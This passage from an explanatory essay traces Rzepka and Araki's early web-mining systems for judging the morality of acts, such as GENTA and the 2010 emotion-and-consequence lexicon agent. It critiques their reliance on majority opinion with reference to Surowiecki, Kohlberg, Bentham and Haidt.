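# Learning moral judgements from web crowds

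## What it means to learn morality from a crowd

Machine ethics is the part of AI research that tries to give computers and robots some ability to make moral decisions. Researchers in the field have mostly picked an ethical theory or a code of rules and written it into a program. Since 2005, a smaller group has instead built crowd-based moral agents, which are programs that decide whether an act is right or wrong by aggregating many people's recorded opinions, emotions or votes. Whether such a program is "really" moral is a separate question. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, set it aside and ask only how to get machines to act as if they were moral agents.

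### One act, two machines

Komuda, Rzepka and Araki (2013) use the example of a stolen car. Most people condemn the theft, especially if the thief wants to sell the car or take it for a joyride. They judge it less harshly when they learn that somebody used the car to drive a woman in labour to hospital.

A rule-based machine holds a list of prohibitions, which would include "do not steal". Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics*, describe one way to build such a machine. The programmer lists the possible actions and writes down what is impermissible as a set of constraints. The program then searches for actions that reach a given goal without breaking a constraint, and compares the consequences of only those actions. Under a flat ban on theft, the program rules out taking the car at the start, so it never weighs the consequences for the woman in labour. The programmer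 can add an exception for emergencies, then limit that exception to exclude cases where an ambulance was on its way. But Tolmeijer and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, point out that adding exceptions eventually makes the rule extremely long. A second rule, such as a duty to help people in danger, doesn't remove the difficulty, because somebody then has to rank the two.

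*Polarization of Consequence Expressions for an Automatic Ethical Judgment* (Rzepka and Araki, 2012) describes an agent that judges acts such as theft from what people write online, without a rule about theft. It takes the Japanese phrase for "stealing a car" and adds verb endings that mean roughly "because", "when" or "if", so that a search engine returns sentences about what follows from stealing one. For each version of the phrase, the program fetches 500 snippets of text and counts the words that match two lists. An emotion lexicon sorts words and phrases by the feeling they express, and a consequence lexicon sorts words for social results, such as praise, arrest or forgiveness, into good and bad. Komuda and colleagues give the rule for combining the matches into one judgement. The program keeps the most frequent categories and outputs "good" if two-thirds of the results are positive,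 "bad" if two-thirds are negative and "ambiguous" otherwise. With fewer than three hits, it gives no judgement.

Given only the phrase "stealing a car", the two machines would presumably agree that it is bad. The crowd should have an advantage when the car is stolen for an emergency trip to the hospital, since people's writing shows leniency about emergencies as well as anger about theft. In practice, though, an exact search for the whole story would probably find nothing. In *Experience of Crowds as a Guarantee for Safe Artificial Self*, Rzepka and Araki (2014) report that their system still handled only simple inputs such as "to poison a dog", and they attribute most of its failures to missing context.

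### Rules from above, examples from below

Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach supplied the standard terms for this contrast in *Artificial morality* (2005). A top-down approach starts from an ethical theory or code and translates it into software. A bottom-up approach starts from cases and lets the machine find the pattern in them. A hybrid combines the two. Crowd-based agents are bottom-up, though the early ones looked up opinions afresh for each act instead of training on a set of examples.

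Top-down systems behave predictably, as Tolmeijer and colleagues note, and can justify a decision by citing a principle that a person can understand. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, a 2020 paper on matching donated kidneys to patients, acknowledges this second advantage but points out that somebody must first choose a moral theory. Philosophers have not agreed on one. Allen and colleagues add that the available principles often recommend incompatible actions, or no action at all, and that some cannot be computed because the consequences of any act continue without limit.

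Supporters of the bottom-up approach also claim that it is more neutral. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) argue that a researcher who writes principles has to exercise a great deal of moral discretion, whereas one who collects many people's views on simple, familiar situations can keep personal commitments mostly out of the machine. They concede that some choices with moral content remain. That concession probably deserves more weight than they give it, because somebody decides whom to ask, how to word the situation and how to count the answers. Even the web-mining agent relies on a little top-down ethics. Rzepka and Araki describe their method as one that requires no programming of moral rules, yet they sorted the consequence lexicon themselves, with "legal" among the good results and "illegal" among the bad, so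 the program was set to count lawbreaking against an act before it processed any blogs.

Bottom-up methods also inherit any inconsistency in their examples. People disagree with one another about moral cases, and their own judgements can change from day to day, so the kidney-exchange paper concludes that a learning system can at best predict some human judgements, though perhaps a majority of them.

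### What people judge and what is right

Descriptive ethics studies what people judge to be right or wrong, while normative ethics studies what is right or wrong, whatever people think. A survey's finding that nine in ten residents condemn car theft is descriptive, and it would be true even if the residents were mistaken about car theft. "Stealing a car is wrong" is a normative claim, and its meaning does not depend on how many people agree with it.

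A crowd-based agent takes in evidence of the descriptive kind and puts out a word, "bad", that users will read as normative. The argument behind the output needs two premises:

1. Most people judge this act to be wrong.
2. What most people judge to be wrong is wrong.

The web can supply evidence for the first premise but not the second, because more opinions are only more evidence about what people think. Rzepka and Araki openly rely on the second premise, writing that their original proposal assumed that the majority of people would express ethically correct opinions about how others behave. Komuda and colleagues try to establish the premise by definition. They adopt Aristotle's formula that the good is what everybody desires, so finding out what everybody desires is finding out what is good. The formula helps less where desires differ, and they admit that values vary between neighbourhoods,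 let alone countries. They reply that one could extract "do not kill" from every major religion and philosophical system, with different reasons attached. That may be so, but people don't need a machine to judge such cases, and the stolen car is a harder one.

Some uses do not need the second premise. Rzepka and Araki imagine a robot vacuum cleaner whose user calls out that the baby is sleeping. The robot should work out that its noise will wake the baby and upset the parents, and then stop cleaning. For this it only needs a correct prediction of what people mind, which descriptive ethics can provide.

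Allen and colleagues anticipated the complaint that using psychology in machine ethics confuses the ethics people have with the ethics they should have. They answered that it was premature to exclude the facts of human psychology, since emotional reactions might be a crucial part of normal moral development. The complaint returned over Delphi, a language model trained on paid workers' moral judgements. Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, presented it as descriptive, but *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argued that a system that extracts general ethical principles from individual judgements is doing normative ethics.

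### When a crowd is wise

Rzepka and Araki took their confidence in majorities from James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004). The phrase refers to the claim that, under certain conditions, the combined judgement of many people is more accurate than most of their individual judgements. The usual example is a competition to guess the weight of an ox, whose entries the statistician Francis Galton analysed. According to the business website Faster Than Normal, the median guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198, an error of less than one per cent.

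Surowiecki sets four conditions for a wise crowd. The first is diversity of opinion, which means that each member brings some private information, even if it is only their own interpretation of the known facts. The second is independence, which means that no member's answer depends on the others'. The third is decentralisation, which lets people draw on local and specialised knowledge. The fourth is aggregation, a mechanism that turns the separate answers into one.

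Each guess of the ox's weight can be written as the true weight, plus an error the whole crowd shares, plus the guesser's own error. If the personal errors are independent and centre on zero, averaging *n* guesses divides their typical size by the square root of *n*. With a hundred people, personal errors of about 80 pounds shrink to about 8 pounds in the average. Averaging does not reduce the shared error. If everyone mistakes the ox for a heavier breed, the average of a million guesses will be precise but too high. Diversity and independence matter because they keep the shared error small.

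Averaging does not improve every result. Surowiecki gives the example of a 100-metre race, reproduced in sive.rs's notes on *The Wisdom of Crowds*, where the average time of a hundred runners is worse than the fastest runner's. Anyone could check the ox's true weight on a scale, but there is no comparable way to check a judgement about the stolen car, so nobody can tell from a large majority whether people agree on the truth or share a prejudice. Condorcet's jury theorem, the classical proof in favour of majority voting, also assumes that a right answer exists.

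Rzepka and Araki saw part of this problem. In 2014 they asked whether most people are really correct, and repeated Surowiecki's warning that groups do badly when members work together or are influenced by a charismatic individual. They observed that Japanese bloggers are usually anonymous and seem to speak openly, which helps with independence, but granted that the average blogger may not represent Japanese society, so the crowd may not be diverse enough. They proposed checking the crowd against trusted sources such as highly cited research papers. This might correct a crowd that believes a conspiracy theory, but it is less clear how a research paper could correct a bad moral view.

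### Kohlberg, Bentham and Haidt

The early systems needed a way to recognise moral evidence in ordinary text, and their builders borrowed it from a psychologist and a philosopher. Lawrence Kohlberg, the psychologist, held that people pass through six stages of moral reasoning. Rzepka and Araki summarise the stages in a phrase each, to which the stolen car adds an illustration:

1. Avoiding punishment: don't take the car, because the police may catch you.
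2. Self-interest: take it only if you stand to gain more than you lose.
3. Good boy or good girl: do what family and neighbours would approve of.
4. Law and order: don't take it, because theft is illegal and society depends on the law.
5. Social contract: ask what exceptions people would accept if they were agreeing on property laws together.
6. Principle: the woman's safety matters more than the owner's property, whatever the law says.

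Kohlberg grouped these stages in pairs, as pre-conventional, conventional and post-conventional levels. The consequence lexicon draws on the lower stages, with categories for penalties and awards, society's approval and disapproval, and legal and illegal acts. Rzepka and Araki say that the first stages interested them most, which is understandable, since a program can count words for arrests and scoldings. But in Kohlberg's scheme, a person who treats social approval and the law as the final authority has stopped at the conventional level, and a program that counts approval and arrests cannot go beyond that level.

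Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, offered a method of calculation in 1789. An act is good to the extent that it produces more pleasure than pain, and Bentham listed seven dimensions for measuring either: intensity, duration, certainty, propinquity (how soon it comes), fecundity (whether more of the same will follow), purity (whether the opposite will follow) and extent (how many people it affects). Programmers found this attractive early on. Pereira and Saptawijaya describe Jeremy, an advice program of 2005 that used three of the dimensions. For each action it computed

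total net pleasure = sum over everyone affected of (intensity × duration × probability),

with pain as a negative number, and recommended the action with the highest total. For the stolen car, the owner's annoyance would go in as a small negative entry and the safe birth as a large positive one. Jeremy is a top-down system, and the formula is silent on where the numbers come from. Rzepka and Araki's idea was to get them from the crowd. Their program estimates the average emotional outcome of an act from the feelings that people express when they write about it. They had also developed a recogniser for how long events last, a simple procedure for counting the people and things involved, which stands in for Bentham's extent, and a list of adverbs that strengthen an opinion.

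In 2014 Rzepka and Araki cited a third authority, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Haidt's social intuitionism holds that moral judgement starts from quick, unconscious feeling and that people produce their reasons afterwards. If he is right, it makes sense for a program to count emotions and ignore arguments. Rzepka and Araki describe their aim as reverse engineering human decisions from thousands of cases. Haidt's view fits badly with that of Kohlberg, who measured moral development by the quality of a person's reasons. The system avoids this conflict only because it takes vocabulary from Kohlberg and does not use his theory of reasoning. Haidt's theory is also descriptive, so it gives reason to expect that feelings will predict verdicts but no reason to think the verdicts are correct.

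### Four kinds of crowd data

Researchers started with blogs. Over twenty years they have used four kinds of record, and the same act appears differently in each.

| Kind of data | How it comes about | What it would hold on the stolen car |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | People write blogs and web pages for reasons of their own | A sentence in which somebody steals a car and the police arrive |
| Votes on set dilemmas | Researchers compose a dilemma and offer fixed options | A click on "take the car" or "leave it" |
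| Paid labels | Researchers pay crowdworkers to judge short descriptions | "Stealing a car to reach a hospital", marked "it's okay" |
| Forum verdicts | Someone in a conflict tells the story and asks a community to judge | A long first-person account with the community's ruling attached |

Free text records what people chose to mention, and a program has to infer their moral judgement from it. This inference can go wrong in simple ways. Rzepka and Araki give the example of "killing time", which a keyword search could class as dangerous. The advantage of free text is that no researcher's question has shaped what people wrote.

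A vote directly records which of the options on the screen a person chose, so researchers do not have to infer the choice. It does not record the person's reasons, or any option they would have preferred but the researchers left out. In the best-known dilemma used in such votes, a driverless car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

Paid labels record how a crowdworker, a person who earns small sums by labelling or writing data on an online platform, responds to a sentence about nobody in particular. The format scales well, and Delphi's training set has 1.7 million such judgements. By Jiang and colleagues' account, these came primarily from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. The method depends on diversity, so missing information about the annotators is a serious gap. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), a study of the moral theory implicit in Delphi's answers,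 reports that for some of the source datasets almost nothing is known about the annotators except that they worked on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

A forum verdict is the judgement that a community such as Reddit's r/AmITheAsshole attaches to a user's account of a conflict. The account gives context that web mining lacked, such as why the driver took the car, whether he asked, and what the owner said afterwards. But one of the parties to the conflict writes it. Members can also read each other's comments before giving their own view, so their judgements are not independent in the way that guesses of an ox's weight can be.

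## 2005 to 2009: the proposal to let the web's average opinion restrain a machine

Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki came to machine ethics from working on chatbots. At Hokkaido University in Sapporo, they were building a program that could talk about any topic, and such a program needs something like a personality. To avoid writing one by hand, they tried to calculate the average personality of Japanese internet users. In *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?*, Rzepka and Araki (2005) call the result "Mr. Internet". He wore jeans and T-shirts if most users did, and he liked beer because most Japanese people did.

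The average also offered a possible answer to a common objection to AI, that a computer can never get beyond the algorithm and data its programmer chose. Rzepka, Itoh and Araki, in *Toward Fully Automatic Categorization for Commonsense Processing*, hoped to have the program assemble its personality from the web, which has millions of authors. This turned out to be much harder than they had thought, so they applied the same statistics to other problems, including safety.

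### A safety valve for the kitchen

Their next application was a housework robot. In *Ideas for the Web-Based Affective Processing*, Rzepka and Araki imagine one that is told to keep the kitchen table clean and finds an apple there. The user would be glad to lose a rotten apple and annoyed to lose a fresh one, but "apple" is just a noun to the robot until it has information about how people feel about apples. A knife on the table with a child nearby is more urgent. No programmer could enter every such combination in advance. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, don't help much either, because the robot would first have to work out what "harm" means in a kitchen.

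Rzepka and Araki proposed a "safety valve" in which the robot should search the web for what people usually do in a situation and how they usually feel about the results. It would matter most when the owner is out or only small children are at home, because nobody could confirm the robot's choice. It would also filter what the system learns. A program that collects sentences from the web might pick up the idea that killing is good, and the average opinion of web authors should keep it from storing that as common sense.

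Rzepka and Araki wanted from the start to make programs that they could not fully control, so the restraint had to come from outside. They called their project GENTA, which stands for "GENeral belief reTrieving Agent" and is also a Japanese man's name. Its three basic parts were Positiveness, Usualness and the Good Feeling Pursuit Hypothesis.

### Positiveness

The program uses Positiveness to separate good from bad. It counts how often people on the web say that they liked, loved, disliked or hated something, and combines the counts:

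Positiveness = (disliked + 1.3 × hated) / (liked + 1.3 × loved)

Each word stands for its number of hits, and the 1.3 gives the stronger words extra weight. Here is the formula with invented counts for two kinds of beer:

| | Liked | Loved | Disliked | Hated | Formula as printed | Formula turned over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold beer | 600 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 0.19 | 5.21 |
| Warm beer | 80 | 10 | 200 | 50 | 2.85 | 0.35 |

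As printed, the formula gives warm beer a much higher Positiveness than cold beer, because dislikes stand on top of the fraction and the value falls as liking rises. That can't be what Rzepka and Araki intended. They write that the Japanese like beer especially when it is cold, that negative opinions dominate for "warm beer", and that a low value should make the agent react. Their earlier paper prints the same fraction, but it also gives a scale on which 5 is very positive and 1 is very negative, and it puts cold beer at 5. So likes belong on top. (Neither paper explains how to convert the ratio into the five levels, so the 5.21 in the table is not itself a level.)

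The weight of 1.3 makes little difference; without it, the corrected value for cold beer would be 5.33. More seriously, a ratio does not show how much evidence there is or how much people disagree. A thousand people who love something and a thousand who hate it give a value of 1, and so do three of each. An act that bitterly divides people would look the same as one that hardly anybody cares about, although a cautious robot ought to treat the two differently. The two-thirds rule that Rzepka and Araki adopted later handles this better, because a divided crowd does not meet it.

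The early evidence for the measure was modest. Ten students rated 90 words that the system had identified as having distinctly good or bad associations, and they rated 36.3 per cent of them neutral. The system also found that most web authors like rain. Rzepka and Araki doubted that most people do, but said this did no harm because the program could still logically express the opinion in conversation.

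### Usualness and the pursuit of good feeling

Usualness measures how common something is. The program checks whether a combination of words occurs on the web, with a focus on Japanese particles, the short words that mark a noun as the subject, object or place of an action. If the combination doesn't occur, the program treats the situation as abnormal. *Straight Thinking Straight From The Net* (Rzepka, Higuchi and colleagues, 2008) gives "a doggy swims in a toilet" as an example of a statement that should make a talking toy express surprise. Rzepka and Araki mostly used Japanese pages because what is usual depends on the culture. For example, washing one's face after watching television is apparently obvious behaviour in China but can be very rare in Japan.

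Rzepka and Araki say that a machine needs Usualness to tell correct from wrong. This works well enough for dogs and toilets, but it is a poor guide to conduct, since lying to one's boss is common and running into a burning house to save a stranger is rare. Even with harmless acts, people don't always welcome a push towards the average. In *Machines Having Other Ideas than Ours?*, Ge, Rzepka and Araki tested a system that detected unusual acts and suggested more usual ones. They report that users' reactions varied, since its suggestions could seem unnatural or even cheeky.

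The third part, the Good Feeling Pursuit Hypothesis, holds that people do everything in order to feel good. Rzepka and Araki noticed that this resembles Bentham's view. GENTA was supposed to retrieve all its other rules automatically, but they set this one above the rest themselves, as its only top-down principle. The robot should therefore act when Positiveness drops or when something threatens to lower it. If the user says he is cold, the robot first checks whether being cold is a bad state for him. It then searches for what people usually do about it, compares the results with its own abilities and surroundings, and proposes an action.

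To test the three parts together, they planned to simulate a robot living with one person in a small virtual flat. It would start with a basic knowledge of furniture and simple movements such as grasping, carrying and pouring. They would then simulate a fire, as well as intruders who behaved in different ways while the owner was out. They recognised that copying the average person could be a problem here, because most people who meet a burglar might get scared and do nothing, and a robot that did the same would not be much use. Based on their experiments so far, however, they expected the robot to call the emergency services.

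### Scripts, causes and exceptions

Positiveness and Usualness both rely on text collected by a web crawler called Bacterium Lingualis. Its designers compared the web to a brain, in which experiences become common sense through repetition, and expected repetition across web pages to work in the same way. They ruled out newspapers because they contain too little about everyday events. For early experiments, the researchers collected about 2.09 million documents from Japanese websites.

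The crawler looks for three kinds of pattern. The first is the script, the cognitive scientist Roger Schank's idea of a stereotyped sequence of actions that makes up a familiar situation. In a restaurant, for example, people come in, order, eat, pay and leave. Japanese has a verb ending, *-te*, that joins one action to the next, so the crawler can search for verbs with this ending and build chains such as "eat, then pay" and "pay, then leave". In 2004 one search took 49.3 seconds on average, and Rzepka and colleagues had checked only restaurants, hotels and department stores.

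Scripts allow the program to judge an act by its setting. "Escaping" is neutral by itself but becomes negative inside a robbery script, and Rzepka and colleagues add that it becomes positive inside a picnic script. This improves on scoring single words, but the examples attach the value to the verb, not the person. A bank clerk who escapes during the robbery would presumably get the same negative score as the robber.

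The second kind of pattern is the causal rule. Japanese has several forms of "if", which express different kinds of dependence, and the crawler uses them to find causal links. Ge, Rzepka and Araki used three of these forms in *Support for Internet-Based Commonsense Processing* and concluded that ordinary Japanese web pages contain enough text to reveal common causal relationships. When the crawler can't find a whole script, the program can build one from single causal links and fill gaps by generalising. For example, if the web has little text about quarrelling with a professor, the program can look up quarrelling with a teacher.

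Finally, the crawler looks for exceptions. In the simplest case, an adjective reverses the general opinion of a word, as "warm" does for "beer". Other exceptions depend on who is speaking. Most people enjoy sweets, but a mother worried about her baby's teeth dreads them. In the test with students, the crawler also searched for conditions that would make a neutral word good or bad. For "mood", it found the calm mood of a little bar as a good example and the irritable mood before a match as a bad one. For "combination", the good example was a couple who both can't eat garlic, and the bad one was a hero and heroine, with no explanation of why that was bad.

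### Imitating millions

Rzepka and Araki presented these ideas at a symposium on machine ethics in autumn 2005. They argued mainly by analogy with language learning. People learn to speak without studying grammar, and most behave ethically without studying ethics, so a robot could learn to act as most people in its culture act without analysing the general principles that philosophers have proposed. They observed that most of us don't seriously think about ruling the world or killing somebody to calm down, and that we would find it difficult to explain why not.

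Few people learn decency from a textbook, but the analogy between ethics and language also assumes that common practice determines what is correct. Correct Japanese is more or less what Japanese speakers say, so a new verb ending stops being a mistake once nearly all of them adopt it. It is much less obvious that a cruel practice stops being cruel when nearly everyone adopts it. The learner's evidence also differs. A child learning to talk hears people talking, whereas the crawler retrieves only what people write about behaviour, and they rarely write about ordinary good conduct, such as not robbing a shop.

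The second argument is about who should decide. Rzepka and Araki ask whether we need machines that obey general rules chosen by a few people, and whether such rules are really universal. They suggest that machines that imitate "millions not few" might be safer, though they pose this as a question and say it is too early to answer. Their reasoning seems to be that a small group of rule-writers may share a blind spot, while a very large crowd will dilute the oddities of any one member. They also wonder whether an average person exists, and invite discussion of what they call "democracy-depended algorithms".

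The web's average might also restrain a machine by leading it to ignore unusual possibilities. Rzepka and Araki calculated that the web had about 40.9 times more information on what to do when you cut your finger than on what to do when you rule the world. With a suitable threshold, a kitchen robot could ignore any possibility discussed as rarely as ruling the world. It would also ignore unusual emergencies, unless people had written about them often enough.

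They also asked, but did not resolve, who is responsible if the robot mistreats an intruder. It is unclear whether he could sue the owner or the programmer when most of society decided on the action. He could not sue the "millions" of people who supplied the judgements, even though they may be a safer source than a few rule-writers.

### Whether the majority's mistakes are harmless

Rzepka and Araki assume that the majority is right. They concede that this hypothesis is perhaps not perfect, but add, "we keep it till it works". Their example of a majority error is the height of Mount Everest, which most people get wrong because only a few know the new figure from satellite measurements. They believe common errors like this are harmless because they don't affect our everyday lives.

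The Everest example is fair, but it doesn't support much. The mistake is harmless because nothing in a kitchen depends on the height of a mountain, not because many people share it. In their own example of the cut finger, if most web pages recommended a bad treatment, the robot would retrieve it and somebody would get hurt. The defence fails where it matters most, because a household robot searches for beliefs that do affect everyday life.

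Moral errors are even harder to fit into the defence. Suppose most pages mentioning some group of foreigners describe them as dangerous, and a member of that group comes to the door while the robot is guarding the flat. The majority's error would harm him but not most of the people who share it, so they would have little reason to notice or correct it. It probably matters that the method began in a chatbot. A chatbot that says it is unusually fond of rain is at worst a little odd, but the same tolerance for error is risky in a machine that can act.

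In *Bacteria Lingualis in The Knowledge Soup*, Rzepka, Komuda and Araki (2009) nevertheless continued to assume that most people follow the Golden Rule. They proposed the crawler as an "internal advisor" for systems that need human feedback when no supervisor is around. In 2014, Rzepka and Araki still thought the crowd's experience was sufficient for housework robots, phones and cars.

### 2009: searching for immoral consequences

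The 2005 paper described a plan, and Rzepka, Masui and Araki (2009) reported the first steps towards carrying it out in *The First Challenge to Discover Morality Level In Text Utterances*. Their program was meant to estimate how likely a short phrase is to be immoral. They now had in mind a talking toy as well as a robot. The toy would listen to children and advise them. Rzepka and colleagues had argued the year before that a list of banned words was not good enough for such a toy, because a toy with the right view on a sensitive topic is better than one that avoids it.

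The input consists of an actor, an object and an action, as in "A boy kicks a dog". The program first uses Google to classify the actor. It classifies the actor as human if the actor's name appears more than 20 times with the words for telling a lie, as an animal if the name appears that often as something people raise or keep, and otherwise as a thing. This rough test was right for 60 per cent of humans, 70 per cent of things and 90 per cent of animals.

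The program then searches for "kick a dog", "a boy kicks" and the full phrase, presumably because the full phrase alone would find too little. As in the stolen-car searches, it uses connecting words such as "because" to find sentences about consequences, where it counts expressions of permission and prohibition, such as "should" and "not allowed". It also counts emotional words, using Akira Nakamura's dictionary of ten emotions. The researchers were collecting a further list of consequences that would strengthen the score, such as dying, going to hospital, going to prison and crying.

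The last step was to weigh the consequences by Bentham's calculus. Rzepka and colleagues had so far attempted only two of his seven dimensions, fecundity and purity, which are the easiest to estimate by counting emotional words. If nearly all the feelings that follow "kick a dog" are unpleasant, the pain is likely to lead to more pain and unlikely to lead to pleasure. The program would guess duration and extent (how long the act lasted and how many were involved) or ask the user. It would estimate certainty from verb forms that mean "perhaps". To estimate intensity, it needed a way to work out how close the actor and the object are to each other. Propinquity, which needs a better analysis of time, would come last.

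Rzepka and colleagues thought that the final score might be the sum of these estimates, with adjustments for context. But a plain sum would count a terrible harm heavily against an act even if the harm had no chance of happening. The advice program Jeremy avoids this by multiplying its terms, so that such a harm counts for nothing. The researchers also needed a borderline between acts that raise a moral question and acts that don't, and had not yet found one. The only accuracy figures they gave were for sorting actors into humans, animals and things.

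## 2010: an agent that looks up the emotions people attach to an act

Rzepka and Araki's group published its first results on moral questions in September 2010. *Machine Moral Development* (Komuda, Ptaszynski and colleagues, 2010) describes an agent that takes a short phrase such as "stealing money" and lists the emotions and social consequences that Japanese web pages associate with it. Radoslaw Komuda, the first author, worked at a theology faculty in Poland, and Rzepka and Araki were among his four co-authors. They wanted to build a companion that would help people in everyday life and could tell right from wrong, so they started by asking what a conscience is.

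### Conscience as other people's opinions

Komuda and colleagues treat conscience as a matter of reason rather than as the voice within or "inner light" that people often describe, which gives a programmer little to work with. They see judging an act as a series of logical steps that can end in a number, such as 1 for a good act, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a neutral one. The material for those steps comes from other people. They quote one writer who called conscience in most men "an anticipation of the opinions of others" and another, William R. Alger, who called public opinion "a second conscience".

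These quotations don't give the design enough support. The researchers credit the line about anticipation to Jeremy Taylor, a seventeenth-century Christian thinker. According to Goodreads' *The Statesman Quotes*, it comes from a book by Henry Taylor subtitled *An Ironical Treatise on the Art of Succeeding*. If Goodreads is right, the line may well be a joke about people who only care what others think of them. Alger's remark implies that people also have a first conscience, separate from public opinion. People usually credit someone with a conscience when he goes against the opinions around him, for example by refusing to join a lynch mob.

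The psychological evidence is better. The researchers cite work by Ross Thompson and others, who showed that children acquire a conscience by learning emotional patterns from other people. This explains why the agent searches for feelings as well as explicit approval and blame. The design assumes that the emotions people associate with an act approximate a judgement of conscience, and that a program can extract those emotions from the web. But Thompson's finding doesn't show that the patterns children learn are good ones, since a child can also learn to fear foreigners from nervous parents.

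Komuda, Rzepka and Araki (2013) later defended the use of emotion with an argument from Aristotle. They argue that because everyone agrees pain is bad, people should avoid actions that cause pain or negative emotions. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. A doctor who gives a patient a cancer diagnosis causes fear and sadness without doing anything wrong.

Some of the same researchers had made a similar point a year before the agent appeared. In *Towards Context Aware Emotional Intelligence in Machines*, Ptaszynski, Dybala and colleagues (2009) wanted a chatbot to notice when a user's emotion didn't suit the situation. Their example was anger, which can be warranted, as a response to an offence, or unwarranted, as when parents scold their children unjustly. They also criticised most research on emotion for assuming, in effect, that positive emotions are always appropriate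 and negative ones never are.

The moral agent reuses the 2009 system's method of searching the web, but for a harder question, whether somebody did something wrong. When the 2009 system looked up a sentence about a broken computer, it found 133 emotion words, of which 28 expressed fear and 26 sadness. Those counts are a sensible guide to how people feel when a computer breaks, but not to whether anyone acted wrongly.

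### Eight categories and twelve situations

Komuda and colleagues recognised that an agent can't simply treat rewarded acts as good and punished acts as bad. Assassins get paid, and accidents hurt people who did nothing to deserve it. A child who gets one day's grounding for killing his hamster, but a week's for spoiling his dinner with sweets, will conclude that the sweets were worse. The researchers therefore drew eight categories of judgement from Kohlberg's stages of moral development:

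| Category | Counts in favour of the act | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences for the actor | Reward | Punishment |
| Motivation | Altruism | Self-interest |
| Intention | Good | Evil |
| Reputation | People acclaim the actor | People criticise the actor |
| Direct reaction | Appreciation | Disapproval |
| Relationships | They improve | They deteriorate |
| Law | The actor keeps it | The actor breaks it |
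| Etiquette | The actor keeps it | The actor breaks it |

Motivation distinguishes a thief who steals a car to sell it from one who needs it to reach a hospital, and intention distinguishes murder from an accidental killing. The researchers planned to start with consequences, motivation and intention, and to leave law and etiquette until last. They expected the social categories in between to be harder to tell apart and to use in judgements, and they mention lynching as a case where society and the law disagree.

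They also wanted human answers to compare the agent with, so they gave a questionnaire to a group of men aged between 20 and 35. They do not report how many men took part. The questionnaire had twelve situations:

- stealing a car
- saving a man, saving several men, and saving a man accidentally
- killing a man accidentally, and being killed
- killing a sick dog, and killing your own dog
- being hit
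- being robbed of 10 dollars, and of 100 dollars
- a son marrying the woman he loves

Some of these situations differ in only one respect, so a change in the answers would show what mattered to the respondents. The two robberies differ in the amount, and the accidental rescue lacks intention. Respondents answered questions such as whether the actor deserved a punishment or a reward, and the researchers planned to rate each situation on a scale from −5 to 5.

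All the respondents agreed on about 11 per cent of the answers, and at least 75 per cent of them agreed on a little over 30 per cent. The researchers call this "not ideal" but promising. If they counted only identical ratings as agreement, the figures probably make the men look more divided than they were, because a −4 and a −5 wouldn't match even though both condemn the act. The low agreement was still a practical problem, because the researchers wanted a machine that could fill in the questionnaire much as a person would, and most questions had no single human answer for it to reproduce. They left the twelve situations out of the agent's trial and planned a larger online version in English, Polish and Japanese. A sample that included women would also have represented the crowd better.

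### From a phrase to a ranking

The agent's search procedure came from Wenhan Shi and colleagues at Hokkaido University. Komuda and colleagues illustrate it with "stealing money":

1. The user enters the Japanese phrase, *okane wo nusumu*. A standard language tool called MeCab splits it into words and labels the parts of speech.
2. The program gives the verb five different endings, which produce *nusumu-to*, *nusumu-node*, *nusumu-kara*, *nusun-de* and *nusun-dara*. All five mean roughly "because of stealing".
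3. It sends each version of the phrase to the Yahoo! Japan search engine and collects the snippets of text that come back.
4. It looks through the snippets for words from an emotion lexicon and, separately, from a consequence lexicon.
5. It adds up the matches in each category and ranks the categories by frequency.

The program connects an emotion to the act only through these endings. The linguist Yoshitaka Yamashita had argued that Japanese people tend to express feelings after a word that marks a cause, as in "my computer broke, so I'm sad". Shi's team tested eleven such endings, and Ptaszynski and colleagues reported in 2009 that the five most productive ones covered more than 90 per cent of the emotional material. The ending *-te*, which becomes *-de* after some verbs, had the highest hit rate, at 42 per cent. But *-te* often means little more than "and", and the group's earlier web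 crawler used it to find chains of actions such as "eat, then pay". Much of the program's evidence therefore comes from an ending that is a weak sign of cause.

It is not entirely clear how much text the agent processed, because the researchers give a limit of 100 snippets for each ending (500 per phrase) in one place and 500 for each ending (2,500 per phrase) in another. The agent sent many queries, and *Automatically Annotating A Five-Billion-Word Corpus of Japanese Blogs* (Ptaszynski, Rzepka and colleagues, 2012) reports that the search engines kept blocking its internet address, which held back its development.

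The emotion lexicon is Nakamura's dictionary, which the 2009 program for detecting immoral phrases also used. It has 2,100 items in ten classes: dislike (532), excitement (269), gloom (232), joy (224), anger (199), fondness (197), fear (147), surprise (129), relief (106) and shame (65). Nakamura collected the items from literature, so they include idioms and similes as well as plain words like *ureshii*, "happy". One idiom for hatred, *mushizu ga hashiru*, corresponds to the English "to give someone the creeps".

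The researchers wrote the consequence lexicon themselves, because emotions alone would not show whether an act was praiseworthy or blameworthy. It has ten categories in five opposed pairs:

| Good consequences | Items | Bad consequences | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 18 | Reprimands | 33 |
| Awards | 25 | Penalties | 15 |
| Society's approval | 8 | Society's disapproval | 8 |
| Legal | 8 | Illegal | 8 |
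| Forgivable | 6 | Unforgivable | 5 |

Most of these 134 items came from Japanese thesauruses. Rzepka and Araki explain that the awards include many synonyms for "prize", while the penalties are words for fines and imprisonment. They had planned to begin with motivation, intention and consequences, but none of the categories covers the first two. If somebody steals a car to reach a hospital, the agent can detect the motive only indirectly, through a word such as "forgiven".

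For "stealing money", the search found nine emotion words. The final step of the worked example ranks sadness first with three, then anger with two and fear with one. The previous step, the appendix and a 2012 reprint of the results by Ptaszynski and colleagues all list three for anger and two for sadness, so the final ranking is probably a slip. The mistake is minor, but the counts are so small that a couple of extra sentences from one blogger could change the agent's account of how people feel about theft. The consequences were punishment, which the reprint bases on three words, and scolding, which it bases on two.

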